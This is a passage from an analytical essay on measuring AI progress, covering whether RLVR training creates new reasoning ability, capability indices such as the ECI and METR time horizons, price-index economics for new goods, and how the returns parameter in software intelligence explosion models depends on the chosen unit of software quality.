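A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. AIME is especially vulnerable because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In 1,024 attempts, random guessing would find the answer to a given problem 64 per cent of the time.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They had another language model judge the reasoning in each attempt several times, and checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on a third,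 which includes many physics problems.

They also offer a theoretical reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let p_c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the probability that faulty reasoning does. In a large group of attempts, the average training signal for correct reasoning is

(1 − p_c) × (α − β)/σ

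where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The signal is positive whenever α exceeds β, so RLVR tends to reinforce good reasoning without ever inspecting it. But training can reinforce only the reasoning that the model produces in some of its attempts, so the theorem does not show that RLVR creates an ability from nothing.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions. On the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it answered, and on a filtered set of difficult AIME problems, it had one for five of six. They found the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. But Wen and colleagues cite another group that found a lasting advantage for its trained model on a newer programming benchmark, so the programming results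 don't settle the question either. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the base model's success on AIME after many attempts, but they can't explain all of the evidence.

A valid solution is useful only if someone can identify it. The repeated-sampling test assumes a perfect checker, and Yue and colleagues say they use it to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its practical value. Suppose a base model gives the right answer in 10 per cent of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 30 per cent. In 256 attempts it is almost certain to be right at least once, but a majority vote would nearly always choose the wrong answer. A programmer with a full set of tests can find the right attempt, but someone with an open research question usually cannot, so the reasoning model's higher success rate on a single attempt matters most to them.

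### Long tasks and longer training

In the forum thread *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a commenter describes a task with 20 steps that must all be right. If the base model gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If RLVR raised the success rate per step to 99 per cent, the trained model would complete the task 82 per cent of the time. The base model would need about 1.8 million attempts to have the same chance of succeeding at least once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) builds a theory on the same arithmetic and argues that improving a model's existing skills can let it solve problems it previously could not. If so, both sides are partly right, because RLVR adds no new kind of step but makes the model able to do tasks that were out of the base model's reach in practice.

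Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon or covered too few tasks. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with periodic resets and other measures to keep training stable. Scores rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in programming and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. But the starting model had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so it is a poor stand-in for the older method. The Qwen figures above also show that more steps alone do not help.

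### Results from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why a falling total can hide new abilities. RLVR usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is indistinguishable from 1. Further training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised the one-attempt score only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

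They also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in training, the model became able to solve some of these, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model's 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar turnover under standard training, with 5.4 per cent of problems newly solved and 6.3 per cent lost.

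Some of this turnover must be chance. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all of its 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, so a second round of sampling would produce some "new" solutions without any training. The rise from training only on failed problems is harder to attribute to chance, because the total number of problems solved increased.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, obtained the clearest increase. In each of three rounds, they identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RLVR. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised the average score within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base model, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Because at least part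 of the new ability came from the teacher, the calculation should include the teacher's compute, as with DistilBERT.

Studies of what changes inside the models are also divided:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after RLVR when it always chose its likeliest next token. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper still allows for modest improvements in reasoning from longer training.
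- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.
- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in RLVR and a clear one by the end. It treats them as evidence of new abilities, though a new internal feature need not make a new problem solvable.

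Ordinary RLVR seems mostly to make existing abilities reliable. The 2026 experiments suggest that it can sometimes do more, but most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than frontier models.

### What this means for the multiplier

If the base model solves a problem within a few hundred attempts, the older method has the ability and the compute saving is finite. The size of the saving depends on the rules of the reference task. On the competition problems in the Qwen table, the trained model does much better than the base model when each gets one attempt. If the task allows 256 attempts and supplies a checker, the base model does at least as well without any further training, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1 or less.

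Repeated sampling does not reveal C′ for the one-attempt task, because it holds the older model's training compute fixed and increases the compute spent on answers, whereas C′ is the training compute of a larger old-style model. An occasional success makes it likely that C′ is finite, because larger models usually succeed more often, but it does not show how large C′ is. Ho and Berg point out that a very large C′ may be purely hypothetical, since there is not enough text for a pre-training run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

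The gain might be undefined if the base model never succeeds, but 256 failures are weak evidence of that, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A language model also gives every possible token some probability, so its chance of writing a correct solution is zero only if the sampling settings make it so. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, which can rule out some solutions. Whether the saving counts as infinite could therefore depend on that setting. A lower bound, such as "more than a thousand attempts with a perfect checker", is again more informative.

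### A minimum scale for reinforcement learning

RLVR needs some successes to learn from. A common version, GRPO, scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

signal = (reward − average reward)/(standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Cai and colleagues point out that if every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time gets at least one success in 57 per cent of groups. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, it gets one in fewer than 1 per cent of groups.

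Since success rates rise with pre-training compute, reasoning training might do almost nothing below some scale and a lot above it. Its gain would then depend on scale, like the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Forethought considers this likely and cites reports that small models level off much lower under RLVR than larger ones trained for longer. But it calls the evidence suggestive, "nothing conclusive", and knows of no measurement of the gain as a function of compute. Measuring this would be difficult because RLVR follows several other training stages, each of which can affect the result.

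The best-known failure of RLVR at small scale may have been due more to the training recipe than to the model's size. Wen and colleagues report that DeepSeek's pure RLVR approach did not work well on a dense 32-billion-parameter model. Another group later reported better results than DeepSeek's from the same base model, with accuracy above 50 per cent when given one attempt per problem. When Wen and colleagues repeated that group's training, they reached about 44 per cent.

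Much smaller models can benefit too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. Its average score rose from 0.092 to between 0.271 and 0.307, and to 0.352 in the best run. Giving partial credit, which lets a model learn from attempts that are nearly right, worked better than the usual practice of giving credit only for exact answers.

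These results are evidence against a fixed minimum model size. They fit better with a threshold in the success rate, and the compute needed to reach it would depend on the difficulty of the task, the tools and the reward. The gain may not keep growing above the threshold. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that RLVR builds reasoning ability in a 7-billion-parameter model but mainly improves sampling efficiency in a 32-billion-parameter model, where its advantage over training on worked examples was much smaller.

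## Putting old and new abilities on one scale

Few tests stay usable long enough to compare an old method with a much newer one. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and recent reasoning models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Neither test could measure the gap between these models. AI researchers have responded by combining many tests into one index. Economists faced a similar problem long ago, because a price index has to compare years before and after people could buy telephone calls.

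### Joining tests through shared models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives each model an ability θ, and each test a difficulty d and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

Models that have been run on two tests let us compare the difficulty of those tests. In Epoch AI's data, for example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort scores 78 per cent on a mock AIME and 19 per cent on FrontierMath. Solving the formula for a(θ − d) gives 1.27 on the first test and −1.45 on the second, so if both slopes were 1, FrontierMath would be 2.72 units harder. An older model that scored 30 per cent on the mock AIME would then have an expected score of 2.8 per cent on FrontierMath, even if nobody had run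 it on that test. Other models can link FrontierMath to a third test, and so on, which makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common.

One shared model isn't enough when the slopes differ, because a short distance on a steep test produces the same score as a long distance on a shallow one. The slopes do differ a lot. Epoch AI's updated version of the index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model has to gain about 35 points on this scale to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

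The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and left out models with three scores or fewer. It set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, since the scale has no natural zero or unit. On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65, and the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. Release dates and training compute play no part in the fit. (Epoch AI's *Overview* gives 41 tests for the current index.)

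### Reading software progress off the index

To get from ability to compute savings, the paper assumes that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

θ = k × ln C + b

Here k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The paper estimates k within three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each with four models trained by the same recipe. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability. With k fixed, b can be calculated for every model, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. Software efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

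Other ways of analysing the same data give quite different answers.

| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from all models with compute estimates | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from the Llama families | about 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Matching models of similar ability | about 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Regression on compute and release date | about 20 | 7 to 40 |

Much of the spread comes from k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a gain of 20. Estimating k from all models at once makes it too high, because the fit attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute.

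The matching estimate works like Scher's but uses ability bands 0.3 units wide instead of score levels. The figure of 10 is the median of ten bands, and the range of 2 to 400 runs from the slowest band to the fastest, so it is not a confidence interval.

The regression jointly estimates the effects of compute and release date, which are hard to separate because the two rose together. It estimates that ability at fixed compute improved by 0.37 units a year. With a k of 0.168, that would be a ninefold gain, so the regression's lower implied k accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between 6 and 20 on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives a best guess of a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, after allowing for training that follows the main run.

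### What the index assumes about a new ability

GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. With a k of 0.168, GPT-4's method would have needed about 520 times GPT-4's compute (e^(1.05/0.168)), or roughly 10^28 FLOP, to match it. The factor is 190 with Llama 2's k and 6,300 with Llama 3.1's. It would be finite for any target, because a straight line has no upper limit. The calculation therefore assumes that an older method could have reached a new ability, so the index can't provide evidence that it could.

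Assuming a constant slope is a separate problem. Suppose a new method has a k of 0.20 instead of 0.168, and the two methods are equally good at 10^21 FLOP. The new method's compute gain is then a factor of 2.4 at 10^23 FLOP and 5.8 at 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who applied the old k to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would record a year's progress at the usual rate and expect the same saving in a small model. This could well have happened with reasoning models. In the paper's data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but the Llama families used to estimate k had no comparable reasoning training.

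A single ability score also leaves out whatever a model does unusually well. Claude models score better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench. Another analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension that separates models that are strong at coding and weak at vision from the rest. The *ADELE technical blog*, which proposes scoring models on abilities defined in advance, argues that it is inconsistent to credit language models with one to three underlying abilities while also calling their abilities jagged. The single score predicts most results well, with an average R² of 0.81 on tests with more than 40 scores, but that figure covers only tests already in the collection.

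An ability with no tests in the collection can't affect the index. The general ECI had almost no cybersecurity tests, for instance, so a model that suddenly became good at breaking into computers would hardly have scored higher on it. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the organisation had to refit the index with 34 more such tests before it could produce a cybersecurity score.

Overlap is the assumption most likely to fail when an ability is new. If every older model scores zero on a new test, the test could be slightly too hard for them or vastly too hard. The newer models may then score close to 100 per cent on all the old tests, where small errors have a large effect. Suppose the old model scores 90 per cent and the new one 99. The formula puts them 2.40 units apart on a test with a slope of 1. If the new model's true score were 99.5 per cent, and an error in the answer key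 for one question in 200 had lowered it to 99, the true distance would be 3.10. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent for each model. This excludes models whose position would be a guess, but it doesn't solve the problem when no model of intermediate ability exists.

Even with good overlap, the index ranks models more reliably than it measures the distances between them. The distances depend on using the same S-shaped curve for every test. If we replaced θ with e^θ and adjusted all the curves to match, the predicted scores would be exactly the same, but steady progress would look like accelerating progress. The estimates from Llama's k and from the regression both rely on the distances, because they require ability to be linear in ln C. The matching estimate hardly uses them, because it compares models of nearly equal ability. This is an advantage, although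 the paper puts the estimate in an appendix and describes it as less reliable because it has so little data.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems by taking difficulty from people instead of from other models' scores. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve of the same kind for each model:

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−a(ln h − ln t)))

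Here t is the time a person needs, a is a slope fitted for that model, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. With a slope of 0.8, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 11 minutes.

A task that takes people 80 hours has a place on this scale before any model can do it, whereas on a capability index its difficulty would be almost unknown. The two measures are still closely related. A straight line relating ability to the logarithm of the horizon, fitted to about 60 per cent of METR's models and checked on the rest, gave an R² of 0.85. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The steady line of the index and the steep curve of the horizon are therefore much the same trend in different units, so they don't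 count as independent evidence.

The main limit at present is a shortage of long tasks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend weeks on them.

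Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for machines. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand takes a long time, but computers could do it decades ago. Some tasks have no human time because nobody can complete them. These problems are less severe for METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, than they would be across everything AI systems do. Converting a ten-hour horizon into a compute saving would also require a further measurement, as would showing that the model is worth ten times as much as one with a one-hour horizon.

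### Price indices and goods that did not exist

Economists ask what a change in prices is worth to buyers. Even if a town spent all its money on just two goods, letters and telephone calls, the answer would depend on which purchases the economists used as weights.

| Year | Price of a letter | Letters bought | Price of a call | Calls bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 80 | $4 | 5 |
| 2 | $1 | 65 | $2 | 20 |
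| 3 | $1 | 50 | $1 | 60 |

A base-weighted index uses the purchases of year 1, which cost $100 in year 1 and would cost $85 at year-3 prices, a fall of 15 per cent. A current-weighted index uses the purchases of year 3, which would have cost $290 at year-1 prices and cost $110 in year 3, a fall of 62 per cent. Both figures are correct, and they differ for much the same reason that the gain from LSTMs to Transformers was 230 at one end of the comparison and 1,400 at the other.

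A chained index updates the purchases every year and multiplies the yearly changes together. The base-weighted version then gives a fall of 27 per cent and the current-weighted version a fall of 53 per cent, which are closer than the results without chaining but still differ.

Now suppose calls first went on sale in year 3. The base-weighted index shows no change, because nobody bought calls in year 1 and the price of letters stayed the same. The current-weighted index can't be calculated, because calls had no price in year 1. A chained index includes calls only once they have been on sale for two years, so it misses whatever people gained from being able to telephone at all.

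In 1940, the British economist John Hicks proposed filling the gap with a reservation price, the lowest price at which demand for the new good would have been zero. If demand for calls follows a straight line from 60 at $1 to none at $4, the reservation price is $4. Buyers' total gain is the area between the demand line and the price they pay, which is half of $3 × 60, or $90. If we ignore the effect of income on demand, the town would have needed about $200 without telephones to be as well off as it is with $110 and telephones, so the cost of living has fallen by 45 per cent.

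The town buys no calls at $4, so the result is the same whether calls in year 1 would have cost $4 or $4,000, or had no price because nobody could supply them.

### Lighting and breakfast cereal

William Nordhaus's 1996 study of lighting shows how much a conventional price index can miss. Nordhaus measured the price of light, in lumen-hours, instead of the price of candles, lamps or electricity. A thousand lumen-hours cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. Conventional methods would have shown the price of lighting rising three- to fivefold, because they track each kind of fuel or lamp separately and don't count the saving when people switch to a better one. Nordhaus estimated that they overstated the change in price by a factor of 900 to 1,600. The same amount of light took more than five hours of work to buy in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992.

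Lumen-hours leave out smoke, fire risk and wick trimming, so the true improvement may be larger. But someone who buys a thousand times as much light does not value the last lamp as much as the first. Nordhaus also extended the argument to the whole economy, which required guessing how many other goods had improved as radically. Light is unusually easy to compare across technologies because the same physical unit applies to candles and fluorescent tubes.

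This makes the lighting study closer to a compute-equivalent gain than to Hicks's method. It compares what the old and new technologies need to provide a fixed service. Enough candles could always produce a given number of lumen-hours, so the ratio was always finite. The study does not value things that candles could never have done.

In a 1996 study, Jerry Hausman applied Hicks's method directly to Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills introduced in 1989. He used supermarket checkout data from seven American cities to estimate the demand curve, then extended it up to the price at which sales would have stopped, about twice the actual price. The new cereal was worth about $78 million a year to consumers, or about $67 million after allowing for the higher prices a company can charge when it owns several competing brands. He extended the result to other new brands and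 concluded that the official price index for cereal might be 20 to 25 per cent too high.

Many economists found this hard to believe for a new flavour of an old cereal. Timothy Bresnahan, who commented on the study, focused on how Hausman had estimated demand. Hausman used prices in other cities to isolate price changes due to costs. But a national advertising campaign would shift demand in every city at once, and the method would count its effects as buyers' response to price. Hausman also had little direct evidence about the reservation price, because no shop had sold the cereal at twice its usual price. Extending the result from one brand to all new brands needed further assumptions.

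The estimated value depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In the telephone example, a 1 per cent price rise at $1 reduces calls by a third of 1 per cent. A curve that kept this responsiveness at every price would pass through the same point, but residents would still make about 38 calls at $4, and no price would reduce demand to zero. The area under that curve is infinite. As a cautious alternative, Hausman later suggested drawing a straight line through the observed point with the slope measured there. If the true curve flattens out as purchases rise, the line gives a lower bound on the value, which here is again $90.

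### Infinite cost, finite value

The same reasoning applies to a new ability in AI. Suppose an old method can summarise a document for $1 but can't prove a theorem at any price, while a new method can do either for $1. The cost ratio is 1 for summaries and infinite for theorems, so it has no finite average. The value of the new method is instead the budget a user would need with only the old method, divided by the budget that would make them equally well off with the new one.

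In 1994 Robert Feenstra derived a convenient formula for one standard family of demand curves. If the prices of existing goods have not changed,

value gain = (1/w)^(1/(η − 1))

Here w is the share of spending that still goes to things the old method could do. The elasticity of substitution, η, measures how readily buyers switch between tasks when relative prices change. The value gain is finite even though the old method's cost of proving a theorem is infinite. If half the spending moves to theorems, the gain is a factor of 4 when η is 1.5, 2 when η is 2, and 1.4 when η is 3. If only a tenth moves, the gain is a factor of 1.11 when η is 2.

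A value index can therefore exist where a cost ratio does not, but only if η is greater than 1. Otherwise the formula has no finite answer, because no number of summaries can make up for the missing theorems. In practice, there is usually another way to do the work. If a mathematician would prove the theorem for $1,000, nobody's gain can exceed a factor of 1,000, however essential theorems are.

Such an index needs much more information than a compute-equivalent gain does. Whoever builds it has to record what each task costs with each method, how much of it people do, and how that amount changes with price. They also have to decide whose demand counts, because a software company and a hospital would value the same model differently, and a laboratory might value it by the research labour it replaces.

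A value index also measures what an ability is worth to certain users, not how much compute better software saves, so it can't be multiplied by training compute to get effective compute. It can rise without any progress in AI software if users find new applications for an existing model or if mathematicians become more expensive. It may barely change after a large technical advance that few people need.

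### A price index for AI services

No one seems to have built a full value index for AI, but *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) makes a serious attempt at the step before it, a price index that adjusts for ability. It combines 21,024 posted prices per million tokens for text and code, covering 3,208 models, with an ability scale based on 4,605 test scores. The scale comes from a logistic model much like the one behind the ECI.

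Zhu first used the approach that statistical agencies apply to software, which follows each product's own price over time. From January 2025 to July 2026, prices fell by only 0.07 a year in logarithms, or 7 per cent. A new model enters this index in its second month on sale, so the index misses the benefit of its arrival, as the chained index did with telephone calls. Zhu then used a regression to allow for ability:

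ln(price) = α + β × ability + δ_month

The monthly change in δ is the change in price at constant ability. In logarithms, δ fell by 0.51 a year (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40 per cent. Average posted prices rose slightly over the period, so the entire fall came from better models going on sale at similar prices. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

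This method is closer to Nordhaus's than to Hausman's. It treats a new model as offering more of a quality that older models already had, measured by the ability score instead of lumen-hours. Zhu states that the index describes posted prices and does not measure buyers' welfare. An ability that no test in the data covers would not affect the index.

The ability score is also a much less reliable unit than the lumen. Zhu checked the ten tests that link older models to newer ones and found that six behaved differently for models released in different years, which could mean that test questions had leaked into training data. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed how fast prices fell. The table gives yearly price declines, in logarithms, under three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's ability.

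| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten linking tests | Without the six suspect tests |
|---|---|---|
| Many plausible values for each ability | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Uncertain abilities moved towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Best estimate taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The regression depends on how far apart models are, and those distances can change a lot while the ranking stays nearly the same. Estimates of software progress that divide by k have the same weakness. Zhu's scale ranks 504 models much as the ECI does (a correlation of 0.93), but that does not confirm the distances on either scale.

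Posted prices can differ from what customers pay. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 per cent, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by early September. Zhu's index was flat for most of that time. The two results may be compatible, because frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent in September, and customers who switch to cheaper, weaker models pay less on average even if no price has changed.

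Price per token is the wrong measure for comparing reasoning models with their predecessors, because reasoning models write far more tokens per answer. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task instead. The first version of the paper, in August 2026, included a result, but Zhu withdrew it in a November revision. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and the revised estimates did not show whether the price had risen or fallen. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI estimate, by Emberson and Roodman, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. That estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level, across different models and amounts of reasoning, and Zhu's data covered too few of these options to test it.

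## Why the returns parameter depends on the unit of software quality

Unreliable distances on capability scales matter for arguments about a software intelligence explosion, which compare how fast software quality grows with how fast research input grows. Software quality has no natural unit, so its growth rate and the returns parameter r both depend on how researchers choose to measure it.

### The Jones model

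In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research turns into technical progress across an economy. Applied to AI software, the Jones model says

growth of A = constant × F^λ × A^(−β)

A is software quality, and its growth rate is measured proportionally. F is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once quality has doubled. The returns parameter is r = λ/β.

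Suppose AI systems do all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and research input F is proportional to software quality A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is 0.5 and r is 2, then β is 0.25, and each doubling of quality takes 84 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, quality becomes infinite in the equation after about 38 months, though some physical limit would stop real software earlier. If r is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before.

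Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If quality grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant, so the rise in F^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β). Writing g for a growth rate, this means λ × g_F = β × g_A, and therefore

r = g_A/g_F

Cumulative research input eventually grows at the same rate as F, so the ratio also gives the doublings of quality per doubling of cumulative input. If progress is speeding up, λ × g_F is larger than β × g_A, so the ratio understates r.

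### Four rates of progress, four values of r

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), apply this method to OpenAI from the end of 2022. They estimate that its compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year (1.3 in natural logarithms) and its staff by a factor of about 2.3 (0.85).

To combine the two inputs, they need to know how much each contributes to research. They assume that a laboratory in a competitive market spends money where it does most good, in which case an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research from 1 per cent more of it. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which puts the compute share at 59 per cent. Counting only research staff and including their shares in the company raises it to about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill take the middle, 0.67, so research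 input grows at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 a year

Their figure for software progress is a factor of 3 a year (1.1 in natural log units), which gives an r of about 0.95. Other published rates of progress give very different values of r with the same input growth.

| Software gain per year | Growth in natural logs | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 6 times | 1.79 | 1.6 |
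| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.0 |

The table shows how sensitive r is, but its four rows estimate different things. The rate of 1.57 comes from small models on easy tests, and the rate of 3 comes mostly from years before OpenAI's inputs grew this fast. The rates of 6 and 10 come from capability indices. A proper estimate would measure inputs and outputs over the same period, at the same scale and for the same group of researchers.

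The estimate of r also depends on how research input is measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models was 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21, when they used the number of published papers instead of OpenAI's staff and compute. Both measures are incomplete, because papers on language leave out ideas from computer vision and OpenAI's inputs leave out the academic research it used. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

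### The same software in two units

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a halving time of about 8 months for the compute needed to train a language model to a given level, and roughly 4 months for the cost of running a model of given performance. With Ho and Whitfill's input growth, the first rate gives an r of 0.9 and the second an r of 1.8. Forethought assumes the midpoint, 6 months, for both kinds of efficiency, which would give an r of 1.2.

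Training efficiency, A, doubles once in 8 months, and running efficiency, B, doubles twice in the same period. If both rates describe the same improvements, B is proportional to A². There is no reason to expect the same r for both, even though they describe the same software.

More generally, let B = A^k. B grows k times as fast as A, so the Jones model for B is

growth of B = k × constant × F^λ × B^(−β/k)

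The exponent λ has not changed, but β has become β/k. The returns parameter is therefore λ/(β/k), which is k times the value of r for A. A researcher could move r above or below 1 by choosing k, without changing any fact about AI research.

What settles whether progress accelerates is how much research the better software can do. Let AI research labour be proportional to A^c, and suppose for now that labour is the only research input. Replacing F with A^c in the Jones model gives

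growth of A = constant × A^(cλ − β)

Growth speeds up if cλ is greater than β, which is the same as

c × r > 1

In the other unit, research labour is proportional to B^(c/k), so c becomes c/k, r becomes k × r, and the product c × r does not change.

The usual threshold of r above 1 therefore applies only in a unit where c is 1, meaning that doubling quality doubles research labour. Running efficiency is such a unit if the model's abilities stay the same, because halving the cost of running a model lets a laboratory run twice as many copies on the same chips. If running efficiency (B) is the square of training efficiency (A), c is 2 for training efficiency. The product of r and c is 1.8 in both units, so progress accelerates. Someone who used the r of 0.9 for training efficiency but assumed that c was 1 would wrongly predict that progress fades.

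Such mistakes are easy to make because authors often state r and the threshold without the conversion. Ho and Whitfill include the exponent c in their model but give the condition for an explosion as r above 1. In a footnote, they explain that the relation between software quality and the number of AI researchers holds exactly for inference efficiency, but holds for training efficiency only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives a similar warning about its own estimates. Its computer vision figures measure training efficiency, and its reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience a program needs, so the threshold of 1 does not have its usual meaning for either.

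Epoch AI's best data came from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record how much each improvement adds to its playing strength. Epoch AI converted these gains into extra computing time and compared them with the number of tests the developers ran. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. It is a careful estimate of how fast returns diminish in one field, but a stronger chess engine doesn't do research on chess engines, so the estimate doesn't provide a value of c.

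Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the condition in a way that makes the conversion hard to overlook. Acceleration requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is r for training efficiency
- the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 per cent rise in AI capability
- the percentage rise in capability from a 1 per cent rise in training efficiency.

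They measure capability as e^ECI, where ECI is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This makes the third quantity about 6.5. If the return to research is 1, the second quantity must exceed about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Squaring their measure of capability would double the third quantity to 13 and halve the value required of the second. They note that the product does not depend on how they scale capability.

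### An estimate with the conversion included

Tadepalli lists a central r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from work by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. A forum comment derives the same figures step by step.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
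| Allow for experimental compute that no longer grows | 3 |
| Replace a 9-month doubling time on ImageNet with 16 months | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns that diminish faster as software improves | 1.2 |

The second step changes the unit so that r counts doublings of research labour, which makes 1 the right threshold. The commenter estimates that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings of running efficiency, because a developer can use the saving to train a more capable model. Without this step, the value of 1.7 would have been about 0.85.

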